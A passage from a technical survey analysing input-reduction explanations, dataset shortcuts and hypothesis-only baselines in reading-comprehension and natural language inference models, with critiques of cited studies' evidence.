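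The stability tests used the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on the same questions. One test added small random noise to the embeddings and measured how much each token's score varied. The other rewrote sentences from active to passive voice, matched the corresponding tokens and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. HETA did better than the other methods on both tests. The rewriting test is more convincing because it compares rankings, whereas variation in raw scores depends partly on how large a method's scores are.

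The paper also presents as evidence of robustness that changing settings such as the temperature altered HETA's evaluation scores by less than 1%, compared with 2% to 3.4% for other methods on a Llama model. This doesn't establish that the explanations were stable, because the highlighted words can change while the evaluation score stays the same. The stability tests also didn't include retraining a model with a different seed, the change that made older methods disagree about which words mattered.

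## In reading comprehension, do nonsensical reduced questions carry real information?

Models that differ only in their random seed tend to produce fairly similar reduced questions, even though the questions look nonsensical. Longpre and colleagues trained ten such models on SQuAD, reduced the same 2,000 questions with each, and compared the models in five pairs. The reduced questions from a pair were 57.1% similar on average by the generalized Jaccard measure, and about a third were identical. Questions shortened at random to the same lengths were only 13.8% similar, and fewer than 1% were identical.

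So luck alone doesn't explain why one word survives and the others don't. Longpre and colleagues considered three explanations for how a model can manage with so little. On the calibration explanation, models are too confident about fragments, and a better-calibrated model would need more of the question. On the dataset-bias explanation, the question writers left accidental cues in the dataset, and a fragment is enough because the model learned those cues instead of the task. On the useful-signal explanation, the fragments contain information that really helps to answer questions, although people can't use it. The agreement between seeds doesn't favor any of these explanations, because all ten models learned from the same dataset.

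### How much does the passage settle?

Input reduction leaves the passage whole because every possible answer is a span of it, so the model still has a lot of information after the question is reduced. If a passage names only one person, the model can answer a "who" question from that word alone.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested how well models answer when only the question or only the passage is informative. To make the question uninformative, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. To make the passage uninformative, they filled it with random words and scattered possible answers among them. On SQuAD, QANet scored an F1 of 79.1 with both parts intact, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Performance dropped less on other datasets. In Who-did-What, the model chooses the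 name missing from a sentence in a news story, with 3.5 options on average. Accuracy was 67.0% with both parts and 52.2% with only the passage.

By this test, a model that ignores the question scores poorly on SQuAD. But the test can't detect cues that combine the passage with one or two words of the question. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT models on full questions from five datasets, then tested them on shortened questions. The table lists the F1 scores.

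| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |

(SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to the original dataset, which explains the odd score of 49.5. A model that gets no question can report that there is no answer, and it is right whenever the original question had none.)

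On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, the first word of the question was enough for 68% of the full score. The word probably achieves much of this by indicating the expected type of answer. Sen and Saffari tested a simple rule based on question words. For example, it returns the first person in the passage if the question starts with "who" and the first date if it starts with "when". The rule reached over 40% of BERT's score on every dataset except NewsQA. A lone "who" or "when" therefore contains information that people can also understand.

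In some datasets, models can answer many questions from just one or two random words. SearchQA pairs Jeopardy clues with snippets from web searches. When Longpre and colleagues gave a BERT model one or two random words from each clue, it scored 45.7, compared with 78.1 for the full clues. The model could probably answer from so few words because snippets retrieved for a clue tend to repeat its answer.

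Longpre and colleagues most often reduced SQuAD questions to nothing, which happened for 40% of them. The model's answers to these questions would be defaults, determined by the passage alone. But the 40% figure looks too high. A model that gets a passage and no question can give only one answer, and SQuAD has several questions about each passage, usually with different answers. The figure also conflicts with the random baseline. If that baseline matched the length of every reduced question, 40% of its questions would be empty too, and BERT would repeat its original answers to them. Given BERT's F1 of 87.7 on full questions, those answers would add at least 28 points to the baseline's score, even if they included all of BERT's mistakes, but the baseline scored only 26.4. Perhaps it left out empty questions, or the 40% came from a different model. It is safer to conclude that empty questions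 are common than to rely on the exact share.

### Pretrained models don't need more words

Earlier studies had found that pretrained models were better calibrated than older networks, including on unfamiliar text. If the calibration account is right, pretrained models should therefore produce reduced questions that are longer and easier to read. Longpre and colleagues tested this with BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, on six training sets, measuring length as the average number of tokens.

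| Dataset | Questions from | Passages from | Full | Reduced, BERT | Reduced, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers | News articles | 7.59 | 2.08 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | Search logs | Wikipedia | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Web snippets | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
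| SearchQA | Jeopardy | Web snippets | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

On SQuAD, BERT's reduced questions are hardly longer than those of DrQA, which lacks BERT's pretraining. In 85% of SQuAD cases, BERT's confidence in its answer was higher with the reduced question than with the full one.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration doesn't explain reduced questions. Their results do show that pretraining doesn't solve the problem, but a model that becomes more certain after losing most of the question looks overconfident, as we would expect if it were poorly calibrated. The studies that found pretrained models well calibrated measured their confidence on whole texts, not on fragments that a search had selected for keeping confidence high. Some of the 85% must also come from that search. Poor calibration remains a possible explanation without BERT's confidence on randomly shortened questions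 for comparison.

### Models trained on other datasets can use the fragments

If a fragment works only because of accidents in one dataset, a model trained on a different dataset should do no better with it than with random words. In one test of this, Longpre and colleagues used a model trained on NewsQA to reduce 2,000 NewsQA questions, then gave a model trained on SQuAD the reduced questions, the full questions and randomly shortened ones. The table shows four of the 30 pairings for BERT. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random and full scores the reduced questions recovered.

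| Model trained on | Questions from | F1, full | F1, reduced | F1, random | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 52.6 | 30.9 | 17.5 | 38% |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 78.2 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 70% |
| NewsQA | HotpotQA | 56.5 | 48.6 | 14.5 | 81% |
| HotpotQA | SearchQA | 38.9 | 20.7 | 15.2 | 23% |

Across all 30 pairings, reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap on average. The effect is clear, but the paper's claim that models from other domains do "nearly as well" on reduced questions as on full ones is an overstatement. The effect is also smaller for XLNet, the larger model, at about 31% by the same calculation. In two pairings, both with SearchQA questions, XLNet did worse with reduced questions than with random ones.

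Models trained on different datasets also tend to keep the same words. BERT models trained on the five other datasets reduced SQuAD questions to fragments that were on average 35% similar to those from the SQuAD model, compared with about 13% for random fragments. Fragments from BERT and XLNet, both trained on SQuAD, were slightly less similar to each other, at 30%.

Longpre and colleagues tested people on 100 SQuAD questions. People scored an F1 of 91.2 on the full questions, 41.6 on versions reduced with BERT, 37.6 on versions reduced with XLNet, and 26.5 on random fragments. BERT's reduced questions therefore closed 23% of the gap between random fragments and full questions for people, and an average of 56% for the five BERT models trained on other datasets. The human sample is small, but this comparison is the best evidence for the useful-signal account, because the models got something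 from the reduced questions that people mostly didn't.

Text that looks like gibberish to people can still be useful to models. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took passages about invented things, shuffled the words and added stray symbols. They then searched for garbled versions that two language models could translate back into the original. Five other models answered ordinary questions about the passages with an average accuracy of 98% for the normal text, 80% for the garbled text and 54% for text that was only shuffled and given stray symbols. However, Duan and colleagues built their strings to preserve the whole meaning of a passage, whereas input reduction can only remove words. A reduced question such as "news" is an ordinary English word that baffles people because the rest of the question is gone.

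### A shortcut that works everywhere

Transfer between datasets rules out cues found in only one of them, but not cues that all six share. These datasets have a lot in common. Three use passages from Wikipedia, and three have questions from crowd workers. In the versions that Longpre and colleagues used, every question has an answer in the passage, so the models never had to learn to recognize unanswerable questions.

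Sen and Saffari tested their five BERT models on all five datasets and counted how many words of each question also appeared in the passage. Across these datasets, more of the models answered a question correctly when the overlap was high. But when a question had no answer, fewer models correctly predicted this if the overlap was high.

This habit could explain one of the reduced questions that Longpre and colleagues published. The passage describes a site with three cinemas, including "the restored Classic", which it calls the United Kingdom's last surviving news cinema. The original question asks for the name of the country's sole remaining news cinema. When the question is reduced to "news", BERT still answers "Classic", and its confidence falls only from 0.57 to 0.51. A model that picks a name close to a word from the question would give that answer whichever dataset it was trained on.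 The cue is useful and a person can see how it works, but it is still a shortcut, because such a model would also answer "Classic" if asked which news cinema closed first.

So a reduced question can transfer to other models, and even help them find correct answers, without being evidence that they process the question properly. Researchers could investigate further by training a new model on reduced questions alone, as Carter and colleagues did with selected pixels, or by changing the question so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

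### Changing the question instead of shortening it

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) replaced words in questions instead of deleting them, so that the result would still read like a question. One passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99. This model was trained on SQuAD 2.0, so it could have replied that there was no answer.

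Welbl and colleagues call this undersensitivity, meaning that the prediction stays the same when it should change. For each question a model had answered, they swapped names for others of the same type, such as one country for another, and searched for a version that raised the model's confidence in its old answer. Their largest search found one for 54.7% of questions with BERT and 34.5% with RoBERTa. They read 100 of the altered questions and judged 84% valid, meaning well formed and either needing a different answer or having none. Swapping other kinds of words succeeded on up to 95% of questions with BERT, but only 51% of those alterations were valid.

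These results are easier to interpret than those from reduced questions, because the question about Oppenheimer has a clear correct response, whereas nobody can say how a model ought to respond to "did". BERT seems to have used the type of answer and the words around the name while ignoring the name itself, as DrQA did when "Broncos" was removed from the question.

Results from Welbl and colleagues also weaken the argument from transfer. The researchers could fool BERT on 90.7% of the questions on which they could fool RoBERTa. Both models were trained on the same dataset, so this doesn't test transfer between datasets, but it shows that different models can share a weakness, not only a useful signal.

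### Training the behavior away

If reduced questions contain useful signals, training a model to ignore them should do some harm. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions, rewarding high entropy on the reduced ones, much like the first entropy fine-tuning. Questions reduced using the new models were longer, and human F1 on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7.

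They then tested the models on the original six datasets and six more, which included biomedical articles, film plots and school exams. They also used Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. The table lists the changes in F1 compared with ordinary training.

| Trained on | Same dataset | Other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
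| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| **Average** | **−0.2** | **−2.7 ± 1.1** | **−0.6** |

Making the reduced questions more readable didn't improve the models' reading comprehension. It slightly lowered their performance on other datasets, although the 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero for three of the six training sets. This is a good reason not to assume that nonsensical reduced questions are a defect that developers should remove.

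This result is weaker evidence that the fragments contained useful information. The training rewarded models for having low confidence on very short questions, and that low confidence may have carried over to ordinary questions from unfamiliar sources. A control with randomly shortened inputs, like the one Feng and colleagues used, would have helped to check this. The only sizable improvement, 3.1 points, was for the model trained on SQuAD and tested on adversarial SQuAD passages.

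Welbl and colleagues had more success by adding randomly altered questions to the training data and labeling them as having no answer. The share of questions on which they could fool BERT fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. BERT's overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 stayed at 76.5, but its F1 on the answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2. On the harder version of Adversarial SQuAD, F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3. In another experiment, each training passage contained only one possible answer of the right type, while the test passages contained several, and F1 on questions about numbers rose from 48.0 to 58.9.

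The two methods probably differ because of what they teach. Entropy training pushes a model to make low-confidence predictions on fragments such as "what", which users will hardly ever ask. An altered question is a whole question with a correct label, and the model can get it right only by checking which name the question contains. A model can therefore become more robust by relying less on shortcuts, but reduced questions seem poorly suited to teaching this.

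### Stripped-down questions and current language models

Because current language models can reply to an incomplete question however they like, their scores are harder to interpret.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight language models on prompts stripped down by part of speech. Level 0 is the original prompt. Level 1 drops function words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and level 3 only nouns and numbers. Level 4 keeps the first 15 words of level 3. On the project's website, the level 3 version of a math problem about a farmer's income begins "Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast muffins four".

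The five datasets are GSM8K (school math problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Easy (school science), CommonsenseQA, and the science and math subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The last three are multiple choice. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
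| BoolQ | GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| BoolQ | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 60.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.4 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-5.4 | 90.5 | 56.1 | 24.5 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.3 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| MMLU (science and math) | GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 44.2 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 2.7 |

Random guessing would get about half of the BoolQ questions right, so a score of 0% can't only reflect a failure to understand them. Adeyemi and colleagues count a reply as wrong if their program can't find an answer in it, and they cut the maximum length of a reply from 400 tokens at level 0 to 20 at level 4. A reply that requests clarification, or is cut off before it gives an answer, therefore gets the same score as an incorrect answer. Without the verbs, a model may be unable to identify the prompt as a yes-or-no question.

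BoolQ is the only one of the five that tests reading comprehension, and it is a weak test of whether a model needs the passage. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models answered 36% to 61% of BoolQ questions correctly without the passage, compared with 2% to 6% for the original SQuAD.

CAVEWOMAN also differs from input reduction in that it deletes words by a fixed rule, without checking which ones the model needs, so it is more like random shortening. The rule applies to the whole prompt, apparently including the passage in BoolQ, so the context isn't held fixed. The results show that current models don't handle every telegraphic prompt well, but a search guided by the model might still find very short questions that keep its answer.

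When a question lacks essential information, the best reply is usually to say so. *AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets that include such questions. Across the 20 models it tested, larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% less likely to decline, on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but often don't say so. This resembles the calibration account, since the uncertainty is present in the network but not in its output. Training can apparently help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models trained this way abstained better on benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty.

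A model that answers an incomplete question may still have reasoned sensibly. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave reasoning models the options from multiple-choice questions without the questions. In one case, a model chose the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, and it failed once the researchers made the options more alike. In other cases, models worked out what the missing question probably was and then answered it. Accuracy doesn't show which of these strategies a model used, but its written reasoning may, if that reasoning reflects how the model chose its answer.

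## In natural language inference, does a one-word hypothesis reveal evidence or bias?

A hypothesis cut down to one word often still has a correct label, unlike a question cut down to "did", which has no correct answer. That label may differ from the label of the full hypothesis. If the correct label changes but the model's prediction doesn't, the model has made an error that we can check against the premise.

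### What the three labels demand

If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true and a contradictory one must be false, while a neutral one could be either. Whether a hypothesis must be false depends on what it refers to. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but both could be true if they describe different boats. In SNLI, the premise and hypothesis describe the same photo, so incompatible descriptions like these usually count as contradictions. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on such data do much worse at recognizing contradictions when the two sentences may not be about the same thing.

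SNLI's writers could also use bare noun phrases, as many captions do, so it is reasonable to read the reduced hypothesis "dancing" as a very short caption meaning that someone in the photo is dancing.

### How deletion changes the correct label

A shorter hypothesis usually claims less. *HELP* (2019), a dataset for testing this kind of inference, gives the example of "happily dancing", which becomes more general without "happily". If some boys are happily dancing, some boys are dancing.

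There are exceptions. As *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) explains, "every" reverses the rule for the noun that follows it. "Every young person bought a ticket" becomes a stronger claim without "young". Deleting "not" can turn a claim into its opposite. But most captions say what particular people or animals are doing, so deletion usually weakens them. When it does, only some changes of label are possible:

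| Correct label of the full hypothesis | Possible correct labels after weakening |
|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment |
| Neutral | Neutral or entailment |
| Contradiction | Contradiction, neutral or entailment |

If the premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails any weaker version of it. If the premise leaves a hypothesis possible, the weaker version is possible too, so weakening a neutral hypothesis can't turn it into a contradiction. A contradiction can end up with any label, because deletion may remove the words that conflict with the premise.

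A perfect model could keep predicting entailment as long as the remaining words of the hypothesis were meaningful. It would have to change a prediction of contradiction or neutral once the words that justified it were removed. It is therefore unremarkable if an entailed hypothesis can be reduced to one word without changing the prediction, but the same result for a contradiction may expose an error.

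### Why "dancing" is an error

The premise in the best-known SNLI example is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street", which presumably means two men. Here is how some deletions would affect the correct label:

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two man is dancing on the street | Contradiction | One of the two dancers is a woman |
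| man is dancing on the street | Entailment | One of the dancers is a man |
| Two is dancing on the street | Entailment | There are two dancers |
| dancing | Entailment | Both people are dancing |

The contradiction depends on both "Two" and "man". Input reduction deleted both, and the model still predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.706. After the entropy fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues, reduction stopped at "two man dancing", which does contradict the premise.

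Simple shortcuts in the data don't explain this error. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three classes are about the same size, roughly 96% of such hypotheses are entailments. About half of all hypotheses with five or fewer tokens are entailments. A model that relied on word overlap or length would have labeled "dancing" correctly.

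If shortening a hypothesis weakens its claim, entailments should be the most likely to keep their label. Yet people were least accurate on them, probably because reduction often left words like "are" that don't express a claim. The scoring also counted the original label as correct, so a worker who saw "dancing" and sensibly chose "entailment" would have been marked wrong. The published figures may therefore understate human accuracy on reduced contradictions and neutral hypotheses.

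### Guessing the label without the premise

The reduced hypothesis "sleeping" is a more ambiguous case than "dancing". It conflicts with its premise, about a man adjusting dials, but SNLI's writers also often used the word in contradictions, so a model could predict the label from the word alone.

Researchers measure how well such clues predict the label with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given no premises. On SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% accuracy from a classifier based on words and word pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that includes fiction, letters and telephone speech, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

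In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that received only the hypothesis. It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Its largest relative gain over that baseline was on SNLI, one of the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to fit a given label.

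They also listed "give-away" words, which appear mostly with one label:

| Label | Word | Occurrences | Share with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument | 20 | 90% |
| Entailment | least | 10 | 90% |
| Entailment | Humans | 8 | 88% |
| Neutral | tall | 44 | 93% |
| Neutral | competition | 24 | 88% |
| Neutral | birthday | 20 | 85% |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 108 | 88% |
| Contradiction | Nobody | 52 | 100% |
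| Contradiction | cat | 49 | 84% |

These words probably reflect the writers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that writers made entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words with general ones ("guitar" with "instrument") and neutral hypotheses by adding plausible details. Writers could easily contradict a caption by saying that the person was asleep or, since many photos showed dogs, by mentioning a cat. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both strongly associated with entailment.

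The habits don't make any individual label wrong. For example, a sleeping man can't be adjusting dials, so contradiction is the correct label. When reduction leaves "sleeping", the word may therefore be good evidence, a learned association or both, and we can't determine which from the reduced input alone. One test is to keep "sleeping" as the hypothesis and change the premise to one about a sleeping man. A model that compares the premise and hypothesis should switch to entailment, while one that relies on the association would still predict contradiction.

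### Two ways to remove information

Hypothesis-only baselines and input reduction both remove part of the input, but they test different things. The baseline trains a new model on complete hypotheses without premises, so its accuracy measures how well the dataset's hypotheses alone predict the labels. Input reduction shortens one hypothesis but keeps the premise, and its result depends on how a model already trained on full pairs responds.

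An experiment in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) falls between these approaches. It gave models uninformative premises and compared their accuracy on "easy" hypotheses, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and "hard" ones, which it gets wrong. RoBERTa was 23.3 percentage points more accurate on the easy ones and scored below chance on the hard ones. We would expect this from a model that uses clues in the hypothesis, because those clues tend to suggest the wrong label on hard examples. But a model with no useful premise has little else to use, so the result doesn't show that RoBERTa relies on these clues when the premise is informative.

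Gururangan and colleagues had tested three models on SNLI examples with the premise included. The models scored 92% to 93% on easy examples and 69% to 73% on hard ones, which are defined as those the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The paper concludes that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", but their accuracy on the hard examples is also evidence that they use the premise.

### Can a model ignore the premise, and does it?

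Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting premises so that a different label became correct. They chose SNLI examples that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, so the hypotheses were likely to contain clues to the label. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

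These are the accuracies of a RoBERTa model trained on whole pairs, with 50 edited examples for each change of label:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label and score close to zero. RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it used the premise. It did worse when the label changed from neutral to entailment, getting only 42% right. Neutral hypotheses often contain added details like "tall" or "favorite", and the model may have kept treating these as signs of the neutral label even when the new premise supported them. Being able to predict labels from the hypothesis alone is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on such clues, but it doesn't show that the model does.

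A baseline's failure can also be misleading. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with two altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appeared equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model could do no better than chance, while a model that saw the premise could read the label from it.

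A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so in the other version they split the clue between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The label depended on the combination:

| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
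| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word appears once with each label, so neither sentence alone is enough to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can label every example correctly without understanding either one.

Input reduction might detect this clue where both baselines fail, because it leaves the premise intact. If a model had learned the codes and the premise contained A, the hypothesis could shrink to B without changing the prediction of entailment, and the remaining B would reveal the trick.

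Feng and colleagues also found clues in the real SNLI data that a hypothesis-only baseline misses. BERT was 88.28% accurate with both sentences and 70.10% accurate with only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples it had got wrong with the hypothesis alone.

In one of these examples, the premise describes a boy "smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with the extra word "camera" the model correctly predicted contradiction. Similar training examples paired children smiling at a camera with hypotheses about crying. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because "camera" seems useless to people. That may be too harsh, since people tend to smile for cameras. The word is weak evidence about the world as well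 as part of a pattern in the dataset, but it doesn't justify the label "contradiction", which requires the hypothesis to be definitely false.

### Do reduced hypotheses work on another model?

In their 2018 experiments, Feng and colleagues used BiMPM to reduce SNLI examples, then gave 50 reduced examples from each class to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction for 122 of the 150 examples (81.3%).

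Chance can't explain this agreement, because the classes were balanced and the second model would have agreed on only a third of the examples if it had given every fragment the same label. The agreement is also high for a model that gets about 85% of full SNLI examples right. Reduced hypotheses therefore reflect more than the quirks of one network.

But the test doesn't show why the two models agree. If both learned from SNLI, both could have learned that "sleeping" suggests contradiction. They may also agree because the label is still correct, as it often is for entailments. In reading comprehension, Longpre and colleagues tested reduced questions on models trained on other datasets and compared them with randomly shortened questions. Without a similar comparison here, we don't know how much of the 81.3% depends on which words were kept. The two models might agree nearly as often on random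 fragments, since both still had the full premise.

### Comparing the surviving words with human explanations

The e-SNLI dataset makes it possible to compare a model's important words with the words people consider important. For this extension of SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, asked crowd workers to highlight the words essential to each label and then write an explanation using them. The rules depended on the label:

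| Label | Where workers had to highlight words |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise |
| Neutral | Only in the hypothesis |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence |

The rule for contradictions reflects that a contradiction requires two statements. A reduced hypothesis gives only half of the explanation, because the premise is not reduced and so nothing shows which of its words matter. For the dancing example, a person would probably highlight "man and woman" in the premise and "Two man" in the hypothesis.

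The workers would be unlikely to highlight "dancing", because Camburu and colleagues encouraged them to ignore words that appear in both sentences and focus on less obvious connections. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that this makes some of the highlights unconvincing. It also makes them a questionable standard for attribution, because a model may use matching words to recognize an entailment. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that workers highlighted 18% of the words, many of them verbs, nouns and adjectives. An explanation made of content words will therefore tend to look plausible by this standard, whether or not the model used those words.

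Camburu and colleagues also tested whether clues in the hypothesis are enough to produce an explanation. Given only hypotheses, a small network predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, but a similar network trained to write explanations got about 7 of 100 right. The word "sleeping" may be enough to guess the label, but it doesn't show what the person in the premise was doing.

For large language models, agreement with human highlights seems to be a poor measure of faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and removed or replaced the rest. They compared the effect on the prediction with that of keeping 50 random sets of the same size. The "win rate" is the share of random sets that the top-ranked tokens beat. On e-SNLI, the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the human highlights was between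 −0.04 and 0.04 for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

The win rates sometimes depended on whether the other tokens were deleted or replaced. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted those tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. The same explanation was much better than random by the first test and slightly worse by the second. For a Qwen 2.5 model, the two figures were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Input reduction only deletes tokens, so it can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

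Sun examined explanations that link words in the premise to words in the hypothesis, which suits a task about how two sentences relate. These are the sufficiency scores on e-SNLI for T5, a text-generating model, where lower scores are better.

| Type of explanation | Sufficiency | Random explanation of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4.848 | 5.301 |
| Linked pairs of words | 4.904 | 6.012 |
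| Linked phrases | 1.003 | 2.615 |

Linked phrases scored far better than single words, but so did random phrases, perhaps because phrases keep more of the text. Linked phrases still had the largest advantage over random explanations of the same type, at 1.6 points compared with 0.5 for single words. For comprehensiveness, the order was reversed, and single words had the largest advantage. The results suggest that linking phrases helps preserve a prediction, but not that linked phrases are more faithful in every respect.

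### Bias in data and models since 2025

Language models write hypotheses with stronger clues to the label than people do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that someone was swimming. "Swimming" appeared 16,281 times in the 133,629 training hypotheses it generated, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. If each hypothesis used the word only once, about a third of all the contradictions mentioned swimming. The individual examples were mostly sound, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked. But if input reduction shortened a hypothesis to "swimming" for a model trained on this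 data, there would be good reason to suspect that the model had learned to associate the word with contradiction.

Debiasing methods try to reduce this reliance during training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that are easy for a hypothesis-only model. Without this adjustment, accuracy on SNLI was 0.20 percentage points lower. This difference is weak evidence about whether the method reduced the reliance, because the SNLI test set contains the same clues as the training set. A better test would use premises edited to change the label.

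Some biases in large language models involve both the premise and the hypothesis. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, gave GPT-5.1 MultiNLI examples with equal numbers of each label. When the premise and hypothesis were very similar in meaning, it predicted entailment 40.7% of the time instead of 33.3%. When they were dissimilar, it predicted neutral 44.0% of the time. It also leaned towards entailment when the hypothesis was more than five words shorter than the premise.

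They then built examples that combined three or five features associated with entailment, again with balanced labels. The table lists accuracy without and with extended reasoning:

| Model | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% → 87.9% | 55.8% → 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% → 81.7% | 54.7% → 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% → 82.3% | 61.1% → 63.4% |

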